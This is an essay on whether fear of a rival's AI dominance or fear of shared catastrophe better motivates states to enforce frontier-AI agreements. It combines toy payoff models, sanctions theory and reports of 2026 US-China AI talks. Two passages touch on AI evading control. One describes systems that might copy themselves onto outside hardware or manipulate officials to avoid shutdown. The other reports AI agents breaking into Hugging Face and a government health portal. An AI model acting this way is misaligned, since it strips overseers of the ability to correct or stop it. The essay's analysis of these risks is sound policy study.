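# Fear of a Rival's Dominance and Fear of Shared Catastrophe as Motives for Enforcing AI Agreements

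## What would be enforced, and what are the two fears?

Governments have begun to discuss limits on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), which raises the question of what happens when a state breaks one. Enforcement means the penalties that states impose on a party, or threaten to impose, to prevent, stop or punish a breach of an agreement. Two fears could lead a state to enforce an agreement. It may fear that the violator will pull so far ahead in AI that everyone else ends up at its mercy, or that the violator will cause a disaster that reaches every country, including the violator's own. A common claim is that fear of a shared disaster produces broader and more legitimate coalitions than fear of a rival. This is hard to test directly because, as of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limiting frontier AI is publicly known. Most of the evidence is therefore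 indirect and comes from theory, sanctions over other matters, and reactions to American controls on chip exports.

Suppose an agreement caps the computing power any party may use to train a single AI model. One party, T, runs a training job at ten times the cap in an undeclared data centre. Two other parties, A and B, find out, and both cut T off from advanced chips on the same day and on the same terms. A's government does this because it thinks T will use the new model to overpower its rivals. B's government does it because it thinks T may lose control of the model, or that someone may steal it and use it to design a pathogen.

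A and B are the enforcers, the states that impose the penalties, and T is the target, the state they accuse of the breach. C is a third state, meaning any other state whose help or neutrality matters. It took no part in the dispute, but it makes memory chips that T wants to buy, and the sanction will be less effective if C keeps selling them to T.

Whether C stops selling depends partly on whether it thinks A and B have any business punishing T. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among states that an enforcer has the right to act, whether or not it does. Justified legitimacy is actually having that right, by some stated moral or legal standard. The two come apart easily. A might act under a clause of the treaty that authorises exactly this sanction, and still look like a bully to C. B might persuade everybody with satellite photographs that it faked. And C might stop selling for a reason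 that has nothing to do with rights, namely that A has threatened to shut C's exporters out of its market. That is acquiescence: compliance given because refusal would cost too much, without accepting that the enforcer is in the right. (An outsider who merely counts the states that joined the sanction will count C either way, which is one reason why the size of a coalition is a poor measure of its legitimacy.)

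### The two beliefs, and a doctrine that supports neither

A acts on the dominance belief, the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI and controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival while losing little itself. A therefore cares about relative gains, meaning what a state gains or loses compared with a rival, as distinct from its absolute gain. A model that made both countries richer could still alarm A if it made T much stronger.

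B acts on the catastrophe belief: the belief that sufficiently advanced AI may cause a disaster that harms all states, whoever builds it.

Researchers have written about both beliefs. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper for a 2026 conference on AI safety and ethics, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts' public statements into a dominance doctrine, an extinction doctrine and a replacement doctrine.

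People who hold the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of AI research. From then on, the speed of progress would depend on how good each competitor's best AI already is, so even a small lead would keep growing. The leader would then use its AI to develop cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation, defences that undo mutual assured destruction, and drone swarms too large and well coordinated to fight. Eventually it could disarm its rivals quickly and easily, and shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. All of this assumes that the AI's developers can still control it.

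People who hold the extinction doctrine accept most of that story but reject the assumption. They too think that superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best humans in essentially all fields) is feasible and may come soon. But they expect loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Amadori and colleagues list several ways this could happen. A system might copy itself onto hardware that its developers do not run, or manipulate the officials who could switch it off. People might also hand over so many decisions, a few at a time, that they cannot take them back. Those who hold this view think the loss of control would be permanent, and they usually forecast human extinction or something about as bad.

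Both camps think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it. They disagree only about whether researchers will find a reliable method of control before somebody builds a superintelligence.

Let *s* be the chance that T's illegal training run leads to AI of overwhelming power, and let *c* be the chance that T keeps control of that AI. Then the risk that T dominates everyone is roughly *s* × *c*, and the risk that nobody is in control is *s* × (1 − *c*). If *s* is 10% and *c* is 80% (invented numbers), the other states face an 8% risk of domination and a 2% risk of loss of control. If *c* is 20% instead, the two figures swap. If A were running the illegal job instead of T, *s* × *c* would be the chance of the outcome A hopes for, but *s* × (1 − *c*) would still be a risk to A as much as to everyone else.

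If *s* is close to zero, both risks are negligible whatever the value of *c*. This is the replacement doctrine's position. Its adherents, from enthusiasts to people who expect mass unemployment, agree that AI will take over human tasks without letting one state prevail over all others or ending civilisation. A government that thinks this way has ordinary commercial reasons to care about AI but little reason to pay for costly enforcement. Amadori and colleagues point out that it may regard another country's extreme measures as unnecessary and provocative. So if T or C holds the replacement doctrine, neither A's explanation nor B's will make much sense to it.

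People don't fit neatly into these categories. The paper cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, under all three headings: as a source for the strategy of staying ahead of China, as someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25% (misuse included), and as the writer of an essay in which AI cures diseases and the world order carries on. Many adherents of the dominance doctrine expect a real chance of disaster. Some adherents of the extinction doctrine agree that great powers are racing, and think the race makes disaster more likely because racers cut corners on safety. It also matters who made the classification, since Amadori and one co-author work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. They drew mostly on statements by researchers and company heads, so the classification covers expert opinion rather than the positions of governments.

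The catastrophe belief is also broader than the extinction doctrine, because it includes disasters from misuse and accident, such as a pandemic that a small group starts using a stolen model, or a runaway cyberattack that takes down power grids across the world. Neither requires superintelligence. In the pandemic case the AI does exactly what its user wants, so the quantity *c* is irrelevant. A minister can think that talk of extinction is absurd and still hold the catastrophe belief.

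### Belief, motive, stated reason, perceived motive

People tend to give a single answer to four different questions about why A punished T: what A's government believes, what moved it to act, what it says in public, and what other states think moved it.

The answers can all differ. A's scientific advisers may be convinced that T's model could escape, and the cabinet may believe them but decide to impose sanctions because it fears that T's army would use the model. At the United Nations, A's foreign minister speaks of protecting humanity, and C concludes that A wants to protect its chip industry.

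Outsiders can observe only what A says and does. A's statements are weak evidence of its motive, because a government that wants dominance can just as easily claim to fear for humanity. Costly signals, which are acts that a state with other intentions would be unwilling to take, are better evidence. If A opened its own data centres to foreign inspectors and held its own laboratories to the same cap, C would learn more about A's motive than it would from speeches.

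### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

The public statements of the American and Chinese leaders therefore show the reasons the leaders give, but are only weak evidence of anything else. They are still worth reading closely because both fears appear in them.

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government would use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. American officials have since used it, or "SI", for AI in general, not for the hypothetical technology that Amadori and colleagues discuss.

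In the same speech, Trump rejected international control of AI and mocked people who warn of catastrophe, saying they had made the same sort of prediction about global warming, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. More than 20 other leaders had just signed a call for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China had. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) that Trump would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", though he promised that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, summarizes Trump's position as that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

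Someone can want to win without believing that the winner will be able to overpower everyone else. A president who expected AI to be only a very large industry could have said all of this, so these statements don't establish the dominance belief. The comparison with the industrial revolution fits the replacement doctrine at least as well.

Trump's tone shifted somewhat in November. On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some "bad elements" that called for careful management, and that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes the passage at length. The next day, back in Washington, he said that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint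 guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them.

Also on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent combined the two fears in one argument. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used for cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The danger he named was harm from AI, and his remedy was American superiority. A listener in Beijing has every reason to hear only the remedy, particularly as the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls that same week.

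When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in the autumn, he said that China and the United States should work together to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control" (Xinhua's wording, reproduced in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is a standard form of the catastrophe belief. In July, however, he had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He did not name the United States, as The Daily Jagran notes, though the reference was clear. These remarks express a worry about who will own the technology, which only a state that fears another's lead has reason to voice.

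Xi's call for restraint also warrants caution because China is behind. Bessent, who is not a neutral judge, thinks it is "probably many years behind" in chips. A limit that slows both countries takes away the leader's head start, so a follower can gain from talk of restraint even if nobody in its government worries about runaway AI.

The incentive is less clear-cut, though, because a cap could just as well freeze the two countries where they stand, with China second. VOA cites Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, as saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A state that expects to overtake its rival should be wary of a freeze. Xi's words fit a government that fears losing control of AI, one that wants to slow its rival, or one that does both, since a fear can be sincere and also convenient.

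### The dialogue and the incident channel

The existing arrangements between the two powers are modest. After the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. At their next summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments did not even settle on a name. The White House said that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry, as quoted in The Straits Times'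 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, kept calling it the "China-US AI Dialogue".

The case for a channel rests on events of the past summer. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks what would happen if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, also distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The victim sees the same intrusion in either case, though an accident feeds the fear of catastrophe and an attack feeds the fear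 of a rival.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff for this. These steps all concern warning. The terms the two governments have described include no cap on training, no inspectors and no penalties, so neither side would have a breach like T's to punish.

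It is unclear whether the November exchange happened. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to swap methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but press coverage of the summit mentions no separate session of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) observes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

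Bessent is the only source for the most concrete result. He said Trump and Xi agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not launch major military operations by itself. As of late November, neither government had explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

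The next occasion is the G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet there in private, for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek version of an Associated Press report from early December. Before Shenzhen, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times he thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was still "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

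## What does each fear lead an enforcer to demand and to pay?

Washington and Beijing have no treaty to enforce, so neither has had to say what it would demand of a violator. But the two beliefs imply fairly definite, and different, demands. In the example above, A and B cut T off from chips on the same day and on the same terms. They would probably disagree soon afterwards about when to lift the sanction or what to do about an ally that broke the same cap.

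### Demands

A is afraid that T will win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the strategy that often goes with this fear, to argue against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) A state that follows the strategy avoids any rule or promise that would slow its own frontier AI, and tries to slow its competitors'. In the paper's payoff table for two such states, each gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Only the order of these numbers matters. So A's favourite outcome is that T obeys the cap and A doesn't.

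A might still sign a cap that binds both, because 3 is better than 2, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that even a state like A defeats its own purpose by racing. But A would see its own compliance as a concession made to secure T's, and would look for ways to concede less. It could exempt its military laboratories or define the cap in terms of the kind of chip that T depends on. It could also exempt its allies, as long as they were unlikely to overtake it or pass technology to T.

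B can't reason this way. If a model could escape from T's laboratory, a similar model could escape from B's, so an exemption would leave that danger in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows how strict the resulting demands can be. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> upwards. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so a company that repeated that run would breach the treaty. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a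 monitored facility. A government that cared only about its rival's lead would have no reason to track so few chips.

The draft binds the United States as tightly as any other country, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. But the United States and China would be the initial members of the council that governs the agreement, so states with equal obligations could have very unequal power to decide who has broken them. Reluctant countries could also face sanctions.

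An enforcer that held only one of the two beliefs would be likely to answer the main questions as follows.

| Question | Enforcer that fears a rival's dominance | Enforcer that fears a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules bind? | The rival and its suppliers; the enforcer and its friends can be exempt | Every state that could run a dangerous project, including the enforcer |
| What counts as a breach? | Anything that narrows the enforcer's lead, however safe | Anything that makes a disaster more likely, even if it gives no advantage |
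| What if an ally breaks the rules? | The enforcer tolerates it, unless the ally might overtake it or leak to the rival | The ally faces the same penalty as anyone else |
| Does a laggard's breach matter? | Only if the laggard could catch up | Yes, once the laggard can build something dangerous |
| When do sanctions end? | When the rival can no longer threaten the enforcer's position | When the target stops and inspectors can confirm it |
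| Does the enforcer share safety knowledge? | Not with the rival, if it would help the rival use powerful AI | Yes, unless it would also help others build dangerous AI |

Few governments would stay in one column throughout. A government may fear catastrophe from AI in general and still trust its own laboratories to avoid one, in which case its demands would look much like A's. Bessent's argument that American laboratories must stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous comes close to this. (Strictly speaking, it isn't the catastrophe belief, which applies whoever builds the AI.)

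A may have reason to withhold safety knowledge from T because it fears T's dominance. Take the earlier case in which T's project has a 10% chance of producing AI of overwhelming power. If A teaches T enough to raise its chance of keeping control from 20% to 80%, the risk that nobody is in control falls from 8% to 2%, and the risk that T dominates rises from 2% to 8%. B would welcome this, but A would have quadrupled the risk it fears most. B might hesitate too if the knowledge encouraged T to train a larger model. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research for a related reason, namely that better algorithms could make dangerous models possible below the cap.

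Suppose next that T deletes the illegal model and opens its data centre. B has what it wanted and can lift the sanction, although the cap may have to last for decades, until researchers know how to control superintelligence. A is still worried, because T still has its engineers and its ambitions. Amadori and colleagues quote a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that America should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits. The timing of such an offer depends on the balance of power, so T couldn't get it sooner by complying.

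### Why laggards matter

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So B has to care about states that A could safely ignore for now.

Those states may also be the most tempted to cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose *C*, which the paper calls a public cost. *C* can be larger than anything a state could gain by winning. Racing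 makes a state faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes that risk.

In one case worked from their formulas, *W* = 1, the lead is moderate (0.2 on their scale), and uncertainty about what it takes to succeed is fairly low (0.1). If both states make the same choice, the laggard wins about 12% of the time. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to about 38%. The leader prefers to pause, whatever the laggard does, once *C* exceeds roughly 1.4, but the laggard will race against a paused leader until *C* exceeds roughly 3.6. So if both rate losing control as twice as bad as winning is good (*C* = 2), the leader pauses while the laggard races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Here the laggard's choice should alarm A as well as B, since racing more than triples the laggard's chance of overtaking.

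The model leaves out most of what enforcement involves. It has two players, one round of choices and no penalties, and both states agree about *C*. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and expect that more players would leave less room for a stable pause. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

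### How much is enforcement worth?

Sanctions cost the enforcer exports, invite retaliation and may raise the risk of war. A toy model, invented purely as an illustration, can show how large a bill each fear would justify. Let *q* be the chance that T's project lets T dominate, and *L* what a given state would lose if that happened. Let *r* be the chance that the project causes a catastrophe, and *D* what the state would lose from that. If everyone leaves the project alone, it costs the state *qL* + *rD* on average. Enforcement stops the project with probability *e*, so the most the state should pay for it is

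*e*(*qL* + *rD*).

Let *D* = 100 be the loss of everything the state has. A would lose 60 if T came to dominate, because a conquered country still has living people in it. Not everyone who builds such models makes this judgement. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) score both defeat by a rival and outright catastrophe at zero, though they concede that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

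C, the third state, is nearly indifferent between A and T and would lose only 5 if T became dominant. Enforcement has an even chance of working, so *e* = 0.5.

Suppose first that everyone holds the dominance belief, with *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0. A should then pay up to 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 = 6, and C up to 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5.

If everyone instead holds the catastrophe belief, with *q* = 0 and *r* = 0.06, both A and C should pay up to 0.5 × 0.06 × 100 = 3.

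Under the catastrophe belief, C is willing to pay six times as much as under the dominance belief, and A half as much. If taking part in the sanction costs each state 2, A acts alone under the dominance belief, while both act under the catastrophe belief. If it costs each state 4, A still acts alone under the dominance belief, but neither acts under the catastrophe belief. A and ten third states like C would together pay at most 11 in the dominance case and 33 in the catastrophe case. A coalition that could share the costs would therefore have much more to draw on in the catastrophe case, even though no member would pay as much as A would in the dominance case.

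Whether A would pay more under the dominance belief depends entirely on the invented numbers. If *r* is above 0.12, A too would pay more under the catastrophe belief. Roussel and colleagues use 15%, at which A and C would each pay up to 7.5. They support that figure with surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. None of the surveys they cite produced a figure of 15%, and the questions were about AI in general, whereas *r* is the risk from a single illegal project. Nobody knows whether 0.06 or 0.15 is closer to the truth for a case like T's.

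The even spread in what parties are willing to give up is more robust, but it depends on C sharing the belief about catastrophe. If C puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, it will give up no more than 0.5, as in the dominance case.

An enforcer that fears catastrophe must also give up its own projects. Aarne and Petrie's model gives some idea of the size of this sacrifice. They score a stable agreement at 1 and suggest that winning the race might be worth 1.5. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning if no catastrophe intervenes, and a 10% chance that the race ends in one, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, racing is worth 0.96 and the agreement is the better choice. A leader therefore needs a stronger fear of catastrophe to restrain itself than to support restraints on others. C can be more enthusiastic about universal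 limits because it has no frontier project to give up.

### Free riding

C may be willing to pay up to 3 for enforcement and still not join. That figure assumes that there will be no enforcement unless C pays. If A and B are going to act anyway, C's choice depends on how much difference its help would make. Suppose it would raise the chance of stopping T from 0.50 to 0.51. If C fears catastrophe, stopping the project for certain would be worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to it, so the extra 0.01 is worth 0.06. If joining costs C 0.5 in lost sales, it will stay out and hope that the others succeed. C would benefit from their success as much as if it had joined, since nobody can protect the rest of the world from a runaway AI without protecting C too.

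The same help would be worth only 0.01 to C if it held the dominance belief. Fear of catastrophe therefore makes C's private reason to join six times as strong, but still far too weak. Every small third state can make this calculation, and if they all do, the broad coalition never forms.

But some third states have leverage. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a 2025 paper by Amadori and colleagues, identifies Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that could delay an AI programme by withholding what it needs. It also predicts that superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years, so this leverage may not last.

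C, with its memory chips, may be in a similar position. Suppose its cooperation would raise *e* from 0.3 to 0.5. If C fears catastrophe, that increase is worth 1.2 to it, more than the 0.5 it would lose in sales, so it has reason to join regardless of what the others do. If C fears only dominance, and only mildly, the increase is worth 0.2, and it would rather keep selling. But preventing T's project for certain is worth 12 to A, so A would gain 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 from C's cooperation. A could compensate C in full and still come out well ahead, or it could spend the money on threats. A state that fears a rival's dominance may therefore lead a large coalition whose members don't share its fear.

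### Third states with a stake in who wins

So far we have assumed that C is nearly indifferent between the two powers, but many real countries aren't. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, could lose more from Chinese dominance than the United States would. A third state with *L* = 80 should pay up to 8 under the dominance belief, more than A. The dominance belief can therefore produce a determined coalition of states that fear the same power, although states that fear the other power will stay out or oppose it.

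Allies may share much of the enforcer's loss. According to an essay from the research group Forethought, American companies will probably develop superintelligence, which would make the United States overwhelmingly rich and strong, but it is unclear which country will develop it first. The essay therefore advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help America beat China, and to bargain while America still needs them. Chatham House describes a similar option, where a state commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs.

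Still, an alliance doesn't guarantee that *L* is high. Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, that American chip controls drew Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the contest with China. Their reluctance may mean that they feared Chinese dominance less than Washington did, or that they feared it just as much but preferred to free-ride on other countries' efforts.

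How much a third state loses also depends on whether winning means military or economic victory, a distinction Leicht (2025) draws in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* If advanced AI decides wars, the superpowers will guard it closely, and other countries will need a patron to get any. If AI is more like oil, a country with something to sell can buy what it needs and deal with both sides, so *L* may be modest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that unless the winner of the race gains a decisive strategic advantage, the losers can resist it together and may catch up later.

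Amadori and colleagues assume that such an advantage is possible. If it is, C's near-indifference means something different. They focus on middle powers, advanced economies that can neither compete in a race to superintelligence nor force a superpower to abandon one. They see three ways the race could end if nobody stops it: one superpower dominates everyone permanently, a trailing superpower attacks before it is too late, or people lose control of the AI. A middle power can ally itself with one superpower and hope, a strategy they call the Vassal's Wager. The wager succeeds only if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war, and then respects the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs. If each of these conditions had a 70% chance of being met given the ones before it (invented numbers again), the wager would succeed about 24% of the time.

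*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a decisive winner could turn anarchy into hierarchy. Under anarchy, no state has authority over the others, and a middle power can play one superpower off against another. It can't do this under a hierarchy, even if a friendly state is at the top. That state may also change, since Amadori and colleagues warn in their paper on the three doctrines that whoever controls a superintelligence could overthrow the winner's own government.

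This suggests that C's loss of 5 was the difference between two large losses, perhaps 65 if T dominated and 60 if A did. If enforcement stops T and A takes its place, with the same 20% chance of dominating, C gains very little, which is why it would pay only 0.5. But if enforcement had the same even chance of stopping both projects, C should pay up to 0.5 × 0.2 × 65 = 6.5, more than A was willing to pay to stop T alone. C can reach this conclusion without believing in runaway AI, as long as it expects to lose whoever wins. The dominance belief can therefore give many states an interest in enforcement, provided that the enforcer is also bound by it.

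The argument's weak point is its assumption of an even chance. Middle powers have little hope of stopping two superpowers that both want to continue, and if *e* were 0.05, C's limit would fall to 0.65. It also matters that the argument supports what ControlAI, the campaign group Amadori works for, would like middle powers to do.

Many of these governments may not think they are in this predicament. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, thinks that middle powers underestimate how far and how fast AI is advancing. A cabinet that estimates both *q* and *r* to be near zero will sacrifice almost nothing for either kind of enforcement, however much its country stands to lose.

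## Why would a target resist enforcement it reads as a bid for dominance?

Even if A and B assembled a large coalition and persuaded C to stop selling its memory chips, T might endure the sanctions and keep training. T's decision depends partly on how it thinks the enforcers would use its compliance.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), starts from two cases in which, surprisingly, a harsh sanction failed and a much milder one worked. In August 1990 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. All of Iraq's major trading partners cooperated, the threat of war was plain, and Iraq lost about half its pre-war national product. It still refused to give up any of Kuwait, and a coalition had to retake the country by force. A year later the United States, acting alone and without threatening force, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees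 from Israel to make it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused and lost the election of June 1992, and in August his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze.

### Why enemies concede less

Drezner argues that targets resist because both sides look ahead to their next dispute. Sanctions hurt the sender (his word for the state that imposes them) as well as the target, so each weighs the harm from a deadlock against the deal on offer. But a target that concedes also gives the sender something it may use in later disputes, and it gains a reputation for conceding, which invites further demands. A target can ignore these effects only if it expects few disputes with the sender.

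The same expectation makes the sender more willing to impose sanctions. It will accept a deadlock that hurts an enemy even slightly more than itself, but it will threaten a friend only if the friend has much more to lose. Drezner therefore predicts that, paradoxically, states will be most willing to sanction the targets that will concede least.

| | The two states expect little conflict | The two states expect frequent conflict |
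|---|---|---|
| Sanctions cost the target far more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Sanctions cost the target only slightly more | No attempt at sanctions | Minor concessions |

The United States and China expect frequent conflict, and each can do the other serious economic damage, so the theory predicts minor concessions from either.

### How good is the evidence?

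Most scholars of the time thought that sanctions hardly ever worked. Drezner blames their habit of studying famous failures, nearly all of which involved enemies. A database compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott covers 116 episodes between 1914 and 1990. More than 35% met the strictest definition of success, and fewer than 30% failed completely.

Drezner ran his own test on that database in the book's chapter *Statistical tests*. He describes the pattern in *Serious About Sanctions* (1998), an article for *The National Interest*. States sanction their adversaries more often than their allies and at greater cost to themselves, but they get less for it. American sanctions generally failed against Iran, Iraq, Cuba, China and North Korea, while financial pressure worked on Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956. Drezner found no correlation between democracy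 in the target and the success of sanctions, although America's allies tend to be democracies, which might be easier to embarrass. Threats of military force made no significant difference by themselves either.

The two Koreas are the closest pair of cases to an AI agreement because both disputes were about giving up a powerful technology. In the 1970s the United States used economic pressure to dissuade several allies, including South Korea, from acquiring nuclear weapons. North Korea, facing possible UN sanctions in 1994, threatened to go to war, and the fighting would have swept over Seoul. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea had American troops to protect it, so it could do without a bomb.

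Drezner also studied how Russia treated the fourteen other states that emerged from the Soviet Union. In the chapter *Evaluating the evidence*, he counts 39 Russian attempts to coerce them in their first five years of independence, over issues including military bases, old Soviet assets and stakes in strategic industries. Since 39 cases are too few to rely on statistics alone, he added a Boolean analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that occur alongside concessions.

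Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, re-examined the same countries and judged that the theory explained the 1990s quite well but that its predictions were less accurate for the 2000s, when Russian sanctions also became much less effective. They tentatively suggest that Russia's early successes gave its neighbours a strong reason to find other suppliers and customers. An enforcer that cuts T off from chips may face the same problem a decade later.

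Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, found problems in the database compilers' analysis that significantly affected their policy advice. Drezner acknowledges that other scholars dispute how the compilers coded some cases.

A more serious problem is that states choose whom to sanction. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, criticizes earlier studies for looking only at sanctions that states imposed. Drezner's own table shows why this matters. Suppose that sanctions work 60% of the time when the gap in costs is large and 20% when it is small, for friends and enemies alike. If senders sanction friends only when the gap is large, they succeed against friends 60% of the time. If half the sanctions against enemies involve a small gap, the success rate against enemies is 40%. Friends would seem more compliant even though no target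 considered future conflict. Controlling for costs removes this distortion, but senders may have other reasons for their choices that nobody has measured.

Drezner later argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that most successful coercion should end at the threat, before any sanction begins. A statistical analysis of sanctions over economic and regulatory goals supported him. If he is right, the targets that are sanctioned are mostly the stubborn ones, and the historical record makes targets in general look more resistant than they are.

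The direction of Drezner's effect is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown. None of the cases involved a prize like the one A fears T will win.

### When should T yield?

Drezner's theory is about the relationship between two states, and the sender's motive has little role in it. If T expects to quarrel with B for decades, it has to consider what B could do with a lead in AI, even if B really is terrified of a runaway model.

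T should yield when

*P* > *G* + *F*.

*P* is the penalty T would avoid by yielding. *G* is what T would gain from the forbidden model, excluding any advantage over its rivals. *F* is the danger of falling behind, meaning the increase in the chance that a rival comes to dominate T, multiplied by what T would lose if that happened.

Suppose T would lose 12 from the sanctions and 60 from domination by A, and the model is worth 5 to it. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) If A is free to train whatever it likes, T's obedience might raise A's chance of dominating by 20 percentage points. *F* is then 0.2 × 60 = 12, and *G* + *F* is 17. This is more than the 12 T would lose from the sanctions, so T refuses. A would need sanctions that make T lose more than 17.

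Suppose instead that A accepts the same cap and T can verify that A is keeping to it. Obeying is still somewhat risky for T, because A could withdraw from the agreement or hide a project, but it raises A's chance of dominating by only 5 points. *F* falls to 3 and *G* + *F* to 8, so T yields. Sanctions less than half as severe as before would have been enough.

If T can't tell whether A is keeping to the cap, *F* lies between 3 and 12. Let *v* be the probability T assigns to A complying. Then *F* = 12 − 9*v*, and T yields only if *v* is above 5/9, or about 56%, so it refuses at even odds.

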